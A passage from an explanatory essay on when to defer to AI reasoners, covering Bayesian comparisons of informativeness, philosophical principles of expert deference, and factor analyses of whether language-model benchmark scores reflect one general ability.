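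This correction requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes, which conceptual questions don't have. For questions that do, we would have to measure how well calibrated current models are.

The careful model also improves a user's Brier score more than the careless one does. When 30% of claims are true, a user who ignores both models and always predicts 0.30 scores 0.21. A user who updates correctly on the careless model's verdicts scores 0.208, barely better, while one who updates correctly on the careful model's verdicts scores 0.143.

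### Why "more reliable" is only a partial order

Some pairs of reasoners can't be ranked by reliability in a way that suits everyone. Suppose reasoner A says "yes" to 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and reasoner B says "yes" to 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The table shows how their answers change the probability a user assigns to a claim, starting from 0.5.

| Reasoner | Ratio for "yes" | Probability after "yes" | Ratio for "no" | Probability after "no" |
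|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| B | 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

An editor who will print an accusation only if its probability is above 0.8 should consult B, because neither of A's answers could lead the editor to print it. A doctor who will send a patient home only if the probability of a disease is below 0.2 should consult A, because B's "no" doesn't lower the probability enough. Both reasoners are right 70% of the time when half the claims are true, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

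In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell developed the general theory of how to compare the informativeness of different sources. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) applied it to forecasters. One source is at least as informative as another if someone could combine the first source's answers with random noise to produce answers with the second's error rates.

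The careful model passes this test against the careless one. Suppose someone says "true" 63% of the time when the careful model says "true", and 47% of the time when it says "false". They would then say "true" for 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones, exactly like the careless model. Since anyone can reproduce the careless model's performance by adding noise to the careful model's answers, nobody should prefer the careless one.

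The same method fails for A and B. To imitate B using A's answers, someone would have to say "yes" with a probability of 60% after A's "yes" and −40% after A's "no". Imitating A using B's answers would require a probability of 140%. Probabilities can't be below 0% or above 100%, so neither reasoner is at least as informative as the other.

This makes the order partial. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) states that if one calibrated expert is more informative than another in this sense, everyone should prefer to hear from the more informative one, whatever their decision or goals. He also states that many pairs of calibrated experts are not comparable. Only the extremes are easy to rank: a perfect forecaster is at least as informative as everyone else, and everyone else is at least as informative as a forecaster who always repeats the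 base rate.

A scoring rule can put all calibrated experts in a single ranking. The usual choice is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest probabilities. The resulting ranking always agrees with the partial order where that order applies, but elsewhere it depends on details such as the share of claims that are true. Users who update correctly on A's answers get the same Brier score (0.202) as those who update correctly on B's when half the claims are true. If 30% are true, B's users do better, with 0.169 against 0.180. If 70% are true, A's users do better by the same margin.

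The choice of scoring rule also matters, because it is partly a choice about whose decisions count. Foster and Hart (2026) point out in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision under uncertainty generates its own proper scoring rule, in which the loss is whatever the decision-maker suffers from acting on the forecast. They prove that forecasts that become calibrated under the Brier score also become calibrated under every other bounded proper rule. But the refinement part of the score can improve under one rule while it gets worse under another.

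A reasoner who is less informative than another may still be worth hearing as well. DeGroot gives an example with two calibrated experts who only ever say 25% or 75%. Out of every 16 cases, both say 25% in one and both say 75% in nine, and the event happens in all ten. In the other six they disagree, and the event never happens. A user who hears only one expert is left quite uncertain, but a user who hears both can be certain whether the event will happen. Even when both say 25%, it always does. Three identical copies, by contrast, are each informative alone but add nothing to one another. A user with several advisers therefore has to know how their errors are related, which their separate records don't show.

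### When to adopt an expert's opinion

Likelihood ratios take some work, and it would be simpler to adopt an expert's probabilities directly. Haim Gaifman (1988) described an expert as someone for whom your probability for a claim, given that theirs is x, should also be x. DeGroot defined an expert in nearly the same way, as someone whose prediction you adopt without changing it. He thought this made sense if you believe the expert has all your relevant information and processes it as you would with the right training.

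The definition is harder to apply when there is a second adviser. You might adopt either adviser's probability if you heard only that one. But after hearing the first, you would normally combine the second's probability with it instead of adopting it outright, so the second no longer counts as an expert.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) focuses on a different problem. Experts can be modest, meaning they are unsure whether their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Principles like Gaifman's, which the paper groups under the name Reflection, cannot allow for this.

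Suppose a manuscript is either genuine or forged. A scholar will be 90% confident that it is genuine if it is, and 20% confident if it is forged. Like many people, she does not know exactly how confident she is. You know all this about her but have no idea whether the manuscript is genuine, so you start at 50%. If you then learn that her confidence is 90%, you can be certain that the manuscript is genuine, because her confidence would be 20% if it were forged. Reflection requires you to be only 90% confident, which would be absurd.

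New Reflection, a popular repair, allows for this by having you adopt the opinion the expert would have if she learned what her own opinions were. The scholar would then become certain too, so the two of you would agree.

But New Reflection is too permissive. Suppose another scholar is 20% confident that the manuscript is genuine when it is, and 80% confident that it is genuine when it is a forgery. If he learned his own confidence, he too could work out the truth, so he passes the test. Yet his actual opinion always favors the wrong answer. Dorst and colleagues call such a person an anti-expert.

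Under their alternative, a principle they call Value, you defer to an expert if you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own for every decision. For example, if a bet pays 1 for a correct guess about the manuscript and costs 1 for a wrong one, your own guess has an expected payoff of 0. Letting the first scholar choose guarantees a gain of 1, and letting the anti-expert choose guarantees a loss of 1.

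Dorst and colleagues prove that Value is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust: if you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. Value is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. So someone who only wants true beliefs also has reason to accept Value, even though it is stated in terms of bets and choices.

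Hardly anyone deserves deference on every decision. Dorst and colleagues note that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They therefore suggest limiting the principle to decisions that depend on a particular question. The forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one meets this local standard for someone who would otherwise say 50%. On any bet about rain, that person would do at least as well by letting the forecaster choose as by choosing for themselves, even though the forecaster is miscalibrated and nobody should copy their numbers.

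### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A user who has found a reasoner that deserves deference on some question may still have reasons of their own. Philosophers disagree about what the user should do with those reasons.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace the user's own reasons, so that the user stops weighing the reasons they had before. Philosophers call this view preemptionism. The main argument for it is that if the authority is right more often than the user, the user will on average make things worse by overruling it.

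Opponents of preemption hold that the authority's view is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, and that the user should form a belief on their total evidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a user 60% of the time, on true and false claims alike, with independent errors and a starting probability of 0.5. Their likelihood ratios are 4 and 1.5. If they disagree, the model's verdict has a probability of 0.73, so the user should side with it, as preemption recommends. If they agree, the probability is 0.86. A user who ignores their own opinion will be 80% confident in both cases. The user who follows preemption therefore takes the right side here but with the wrong confidence, which matters to an editor who prints only claims with a probability above 0.8.

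There are also more general objections to preemption, and AI makes them more pressing:

- A user who has set their own reasons aside may accept an outrageous verdict. AI systems are opaque and often give none of the signs that usually warn people of a mistake.
- Deference to a bad authority can entrench itself, because the user no longer consults anything that might expose the authority as bad.
- Users can lose touch with the grounds for their beliefs, and professionals who always defer may lose the skill to check the answers.

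Preemptionists can reply that their rule applies only to genuine authorities, and that anyone who defers to a bad source has mistaken it for one. This is a fair defence of the rule, but users still need a way to identify authorities. An outrageous verdict is evidence that a system is not an authority, and only someone who still consults their own reasons can recognise the verdict as outrageous.

The total-evidence view has its own problem, double counting. Suppose the careful model has moved a user from 0.30 to 0.63, and the user also knows a fact that favours the claim by 3 to 1. If the model's verdict does not depend on that fact, the user should multiply the odds by 3 and reach 0.84. But if the model already took the fact into account, the user would be counting the same evidence twice. Novices will struggle to tell these cases apart, and cranks will think they know something the experts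 have missed.

DeGroot's suggested remedy is to tell the expert everything relevant you know. This works well for facts, but sharing opinions makes sycophancy more likely.

A version of the total-evidence view designed for AI makes deference the default. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if the claim lies outside the domain where the system has been validated, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if the user has independent reasons that the system probably hasn't considered. In everyday cases where none of these conditions holds, the view is quite close to preemptionism. But the user who asked about future generations cannot rely on the default, because nobody has validated the model in ethics.

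## One factor behind many benchmark scores

Nobody has validated the model's judgment in ethics, but researchers have tested hundreds of models in subjects that have answer keys. The test scores can show whether reasoning strength is one thing in the statistical sense, meaning that models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others.

Psychologists have asked the same question about people for over a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, accounted for it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical regularity in the scores from g as a mental capacity that causes it. Spearman's kind of analysis can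 show that the regularity exists, but not that a mental capacity causes it.

### How to extract a general factor

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each person or model and a column for each test. Tests use different scales, so researchers first standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every test a variance of 1. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests and use these correlations to find the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across the people or models, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

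Suppose three standardised tests each correlate at 0.7 with the other two. The tests are interchangeable, so the first component gives each a weight of 1/√3. The unweighted sum of the scores has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.7 = 7.2, because each test contributes 1 and each of the three pairs contributes its correlation twice. The weights divide this by 3, leaving 2.4. The total variance of the three tests is 3, so the first component accounts for 2.4 / 3 = 80% of it. If the tests were uncorrelated, the same weighted sum would have a variance of 3 / 3 = 1, or 33% of the total.

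With three tests, then, 33% is the least the first component can hold, and it indicates no general factor at all. For k tests that all correlate at r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The first principal component explains 72.5% of the variance in scores when twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.7, and about 8% when the tests are uncorrelated. This share also depends on the number of tests, even when the correlation stays the same.

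Many researchers prefer factor analysis, which treats each score as partly the result of shared factors and partly specific to the test. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so in the three-test example each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84. The factor explains the square of the loading, or 70%, of each test's variance. The first principal component accounted for 80% of the variance in the same data because it also picks up some of the variance specific to each test. Some studies instead report a factor's share of the common variance, which excludes the variance specific to each test. By that measure, the single factor in this example explains 100%.

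Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue, and in the example the three eigenvalues are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Kaiser's rule keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning those with more variance than a single test. Parallel analysis keeps components with larger eigenvalues than random tables of the same size would produce. Both rules can identify a dominant factor but not its cause. The first component would hold 100% of the variance for the three imaginary firms' original models, even though the models have separate skills.

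### The first studies of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023 and included several versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but the best summary they found had three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), core language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

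The factors overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between reasoning and comprehension. But models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling factor.

The reasoning factor combined different kinds of tasks. Mathematics problems loaded heavily on it, but so did a test for social bias and a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Two tests of deductive reasoning loaded only weakly. The statistical fit was also poor, as expected with about as many tasks as models. A second, Bayesian analysis, better suited to small samples, produced broadly the same three groups.

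Finding three distinguishable abilities in this study doesn't rule out a strong general factor, because the three factors are a rotated solution. Once researchers have chosen the number of factors, they usually rotate them, which means replacing them with mixtures that are easier to interpret. This spreads the first factor's variance over the others. The average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks implies that the first principal component held at least 57% of the variance before rotation.

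*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies of one another, so the study kept only 591. The correlations between its 12 tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. In people, correlations between varied mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.50.

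The researchers had expected four groups of abilities under a general factor, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor did not fit well either. They settled on a model with a general factor that influenced all 12 tests and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

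Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and longer tests have less random error to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in people. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities. None were spatial, and nine of the 12 used different parts of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Three tests of general knowledge were so similar that they correlated at 0.98 or 0.99.

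One pair of tests resembles the case of the user with an ethics question. Scores on a test combining international law, business ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.84 with scores on one combining statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. This is strong evidence that models with more knowledge of mathematics also know more about ethics and law. But the tests used multiple-choice questions with accepted answers, and a model can know what philosophers have written without being able to judge a new argument.

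### Newer models and wider batteries

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising, conversation, and legal and medical questions. They used principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis, and kept eight factors, based on Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. They do not claim that eight is uniquely correct, but all eight factors reappeared when they left out 30% of the models at random.

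Only one of the eight factors has "reasoning" in its name, and graduate-level science questions load most heavily on it. A set of school mathematics problems loads instead on the factors for specialist knowledge and precision. The factor for social and ethical judgment is weak, since its strongest loading, for detecting toxic comments, is only 0.38.

Finding eight factors is weaker evidence against a general factor than it may seem, because Maimon and colleagues assume that the factors are uncorrelated. Under that assumption, a general ability could not appear as a correlation between factors and would instead be divided among the eight. Their study does show that average scores hide substantial differences between models. Two models with nearly identical ratings from human users had clearly different profiles across the eight factors.

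Studies of more recent models have mostly found one factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers. The benchmarks cover science, coding, competition mathematics, long documents, following instructions and using software tools. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

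Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But scores on one test, a visual puzzle in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but a result so close to zero suggests that the usual benchmarks may agree partly because they test similar things.

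*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, from a July 2026 snapshot of the same firm's leaderboard. The snapshot had 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. (A rank correlation compares the order in which two tests place the models and ignores the size of the gaps.) The first principal component held 79% of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, while the second component's was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data could produce.

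The four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu also predicted models' scores on each one from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%, but this improvement disappeared with another family of prediction methods. A single number therefore accounts for most of the differences between models on these benchmarks, and it is unclear how much more additional factors would explain. Zhu's findings are not independent of Haznitrama and colleagues' findings, because both studies used data from the same leaderboard, including many of the same benchmarks.

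### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one number captures most of the differences between models, a natural next step is to calculate it for every model, but few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what they would need to have a score for every model on every benchmark.

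The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. It assigns a capability C to each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α to each benchmark. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second, while a model at 140 should score 39% and 25%. The steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty better, but is worse at separating models that are all far above or below it.

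Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through a third model. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Model C scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, C is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 20 points apart. A score of 50% means a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so B is 20 points more capable than A. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, with a range of plausible values for each.

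The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. The formula does not use a model's release date, size or developer.

The index cannot show that capability is one thing, because the formula gives each model only one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model and that they chose one for simplicity. How closely the formula reproduces the actual scores can count as evidence. It accounted for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. This is a fairly lenient test, since the same scores were used to make the estimates, but a single number would have fit much worse if the benchmarks had been unrelated.

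Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's description of its method swaps the last two figures, probably by mistake. Either way, the gap is small, so a mathematics benchmark predicts how models rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts how they rank on another mathematics benchmark.

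Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a separate analysis of the index's data, reports that the first principal component explains about half the variance. Every benchmark it lists for this component has a positive weight, and most of the weights are similar in size. A second component was borderline statistically significant.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

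| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, rotated | Three factors: 33%, 31%, 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor plus a smaller one | General factor: 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Principal axis factoring | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | One factor: 75% |
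| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Principal components | First component: 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components, gaps filled in | First component: about 50% |

Ilić and Gignac reported 66% for the general factor because their method assigned some of the shared variance to the smaller factor and to particular pairs of similar tests. Their average correlation of 0.73 implies that a first principal component would have held at least 75% of the variance. The rise in the table from 66% in 2024 to 79% in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the general factor grew.

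The choices matter a lot even within a single study. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. This share rose to 90.2% when he kept only one configuration of each model, and to 94.5% when he used rank correlations instead of ordinary ones.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are sampled. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, so a sample that spans many years tends to produce high correlations. Epoch AI points out that results can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer treats this result as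 provisional, and four models are too few to establish a trend, but it shows how much the figure can change with the sample.

Researchers also handle missing scores differently. Zhu used only the 96 configurations, out of 421 in his wider sample, that had a score on every benchmark. Those 96 may not be typical, because someone chose to run every benchmark on them. Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which can strengthen or weaken the correlations between benchmarks. These estimates may be one reason its first component accounts for only about half the variance. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.73, the median in its other analysis, the first component would account for at least 73%. Epoch AI's two analyses also used different sets of benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the estimates.

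The correlations are easier to compare than the percentages, although they too depend on the choice of models and tests. The averages and medians run from 0.56 to 0.79, across samples ranging from GPT-3 to models on a July 2026 leaderboard. Language models therefore show a strong positive manifold on commonly used benchmarks, usually stronger than the one in people. A high score in mathematics is good evidence that a model will also score well on coding or science questions. The correlations would look much the same whether they came from one underlying ability or from developers improving many separate skills at once.

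## What a common factor shows about the underlying ability

The natural explanation for these correlations is that models use the same ability on every test. If models differ in how well they reason, and every benchmark requires some reasoning, the better reasoners will score higher on all of them. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes the same theory about people, in which general intelligence exists within each person, causes their performance, and has benefits that carry over from one task to another.

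The correlations support this theory only to the extent that they would be less likely if it were false, and several other mechanisms would also produce them. For example, the general factor might be what *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls "formative", meaning that it results from the scores rather than causing them, as national income results from what people and firms earn.

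### Thomson's many small skills

By 1914, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realised that Spearman's data did not require a general factor, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). He supposed instead that the mind has many small components, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 small skills, and having one makes a person no more likely to have another. A law test uses a random 700 of them, a mathematics test uses another random 700, and each skill counts equally. On average, the mathematics test will include 70% of the law test's skills, so the two tests will share 490. The correlation between them is the number of shared skills divided by the number in each test, or 490 / 700 = 0.7. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that if the tests use different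 proportions of the skills, p₁ and p₂, the expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). A test that uses 90% of the skills and one that uses 40% should therefore correlate at 0.6.

If twelve tests each used 70% of the 1,000 skills, their first principal component would explain about 72.5% of the variance, which is close to what researchers have found in language models. Yet this imaginary mind has no general ability. The factor estimates the total of all the skills, which correlates with each test at √0.7, or about 0.84. Although people don't use that total to answer questions, it is useful for ranking them.

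In a language model, the small skills might include copying a number without error, working out what "it" refers to, and handling a multiple-choice format. Questions in law and mathematics both require these skills. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, the sampling model makes the positive manifold essentially an artefact of measurement. The correlations would disappear if each test measured only what its designers intended, but it seems impossible to create tests that pure.

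Tredoux has two good objections to Thomson. The first is that every bond can contribute to any test, so Thomson has only cut Spearman's factor into small pieces of general ability. The second is that complex problems have steps that depend on one another, and having more skills does not put those steps in order. Something has to coordinate them, and Tredoux thinks any explanation of general intelligence must include it. This matters for reasoning because someone can be competent at every step of a proof and still lose track of what they have established.

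These objections make Thomson's model less plausible as a description of how a mind works, but the correlations still do not establish a single cause. *Measuring mental capacity* finds the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they describe the brain very differently. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that Thomson's model can come arbitrarily close to the correlations a factor model produces.

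The difference still matters to a developer. If the law and mathematics tests share 490 skills, each also uses 210 that the other does not. Training that improves only the 210 skills used just in mathematics would raise the mathematics score but not the law score, even though the two had always moved together.

### Abilities that overlap or help each other

Later psychologists changed Thomson's assumption that tests draw on all components equally. In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, which *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* summarises, tests draw more often on domain-general processes than on domain-specific ones. For example, tests of vocabulary and geometry might both require sustained attention, but only the vocabulary test requires knowing the word "obdurate". In this theory, the general factor results from the overlap and does not cause anything.

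Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by how abilities develop. Each ability grows partly by itself and partly with help from the others. For example, a child who reads well learns more from an arithmetic textbook. Abilities that started out unrelated can therefore become correlated. Something similar could happen in pre-training if, say, learning to follow long sentences helps a network learn from both contracts and proofs.

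### Differences in date, size and data

A sample of AI models also differs from a sample of people in ways that make correlations more likely. One difference is that the models were released at different times, and newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a time trend shared by all benchmarks and noise that is independent for each benchmark. If the trend has a variance of 4 across the models and the noise has a variance of 1, any two benchmarks will correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, even though their scores would be uncorrelated among models released at the same time.

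Krakauer tested how much the trend matters by estimating each benchmark's average improvement over time and subtracting it from the scores. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The trend therefore inflates the factor but does not account for all of it. Models that are better at mathematics than expected for their release date also tend to be better at coding than expected.

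Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly short puzzles in logic and language. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

Neither adjustment gives the true strength of a general factor. If larger or newer models are better reasoners, removing the effect of size or date also removes some of the ability researchers want to measure. The remaining correlations could also have other external causes, such as how much a developer spent on cleaning its training text or how carefully it tuned the model afterwards.

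Krakauer also points out that developers train models on overlapping internet text, which could create correlations without any shared mechanism. Shared text can't do this if every model learns the same amount from it, because correlations come from differences between models. But if one developer uses twice as much of the common text as another, or filters it better, its model may improve in law, chemistry and history together. Developers also know which benchmarks buyers and journalists look at, and work on many of them at once.

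### A deep world and a contingent world

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain the benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by increasing that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

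Both worlds have precedents in the history of AI. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as one would expect in a contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because training them only to predict web text enabled them to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The two worlds produce roughly the same benchmark scores, so Epoch AI looked for clues in the variation that the first component doesn't explain. The second component weights tests of operating a computer, doing office work and playing the factory-building game Factorio positively, and tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics negatively. A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude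 Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks. If developers could only raise one general ability, that work should also have made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it did not. Epoch AI treats this as a little evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak because the component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI's estimates of missing scores may also have exaggerated the component, because each estimate is based on similar models, which often come from the same developer.

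Developers' spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries is better evidence that training in one subject doesn't carry over to others, because they would have little reason to pay for these tasks if general improvement did the same job. But they might pay even if the training did carry over, since a medical training task could improve both medical answers and reasoning in general.

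The distinction affects what to expect on conceptual questions. In a contingent world, each benchmark improvement takes separate work, and developers will find it hard to improve models on questions that nobody can grade. In a deep world, work on mathematics would also make models better at ethics and philosophy, without anyone training for those subjects.

### Signs that the factor is splitting

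Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. The first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived, but this is weak evidence because the later figure rests on only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the models are like. Krakauer accepts that a second factor cannot be tested with so few models.

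A more reliable comparison leaves out those four. On five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released in the year to March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the next six months. The models within each period were released only months apart, so the time trend is unlikely to have inflated either figure much. Seven models is a very small sample, though, and in Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 the first component explained 79% of the variance, which gives no sign that the decline has continued.

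Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a hidden trade-off, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but arithmetic alone would produce this average. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, what is left of a model's five scores must add up to nearly zero, so a model with a high remainder on one test tends to have low remainders on others. Five quantities of equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

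Among the remaining correlations, competition mathematics still went with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). This could mean that working through hard problems is a different ability from carrying out routine procedures. But when Krakauer analysed the two periods separately, the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. A stable division between abilities should not depend so much on which models are in the sample.

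### One axis or four

Comparing models with people shows more clearly why one number isn't enough. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do poorly on the puzzles and well on the science. A single score can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science.

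A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index scores every model and every group of human test-takers on four abilities. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). They also built a version with a single axis, which excludes eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI. Excluding tests that don't fit a single axis can make that axis look more adequate than it is.

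The four-axis version predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than the single-axis version did, by about 30 times the stated margin of error. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the average test-taker had about six. With so little data, repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs ranked the human groups and 18 of the models differently, while fitting the scores equally well.

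These results don't establish that language models have four reasoning abilities. The sample included people, who differ from models far more than models differ from each other, so some of the improvement probably comes from describing that difference. The legacy axis may reflect the age of the tests more than a distinct ability, because nobody has run its most typical benchmarks on models released after mid-2024. The puzzle results are stronger evidence of separate abilities. People and models rank in opposite orders on abstract patterns and science questions, which would not happen if both tasks measured the same ability.

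### Whether benchmarks measure what they are named after

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Kearns focuses on two requirements. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability correlate, so a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another. Discriminant validity means that these scores correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other things. If mathematics scores correlated just as well with geography trivia scores as with each other, there would be little reason to attribute the mathematics scores to mathematical ability.

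Current benchmarks easily meet the first requirement but not the second. For instance, Epoch AI found rank correlations only slightly higher within subjects than between them. We may therefore learn little about reasoning from a "reasoning" benchmark that we couldn't learn from a knowledge benchmark.

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor explained 72% of the common variance and was moderately related to size. He then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores along S-shaped curves. In this model, the dominant factor split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, and he concluded that the original factor was illusory.

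Kearns's own results do not fully support this. When he used the S-shaped curves but left size out, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The split therefore came from how he converted the scores, and adjusting for size contributed very little. His model also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better on average than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kearns says his analysis is observational and cannot show what causes the scores.

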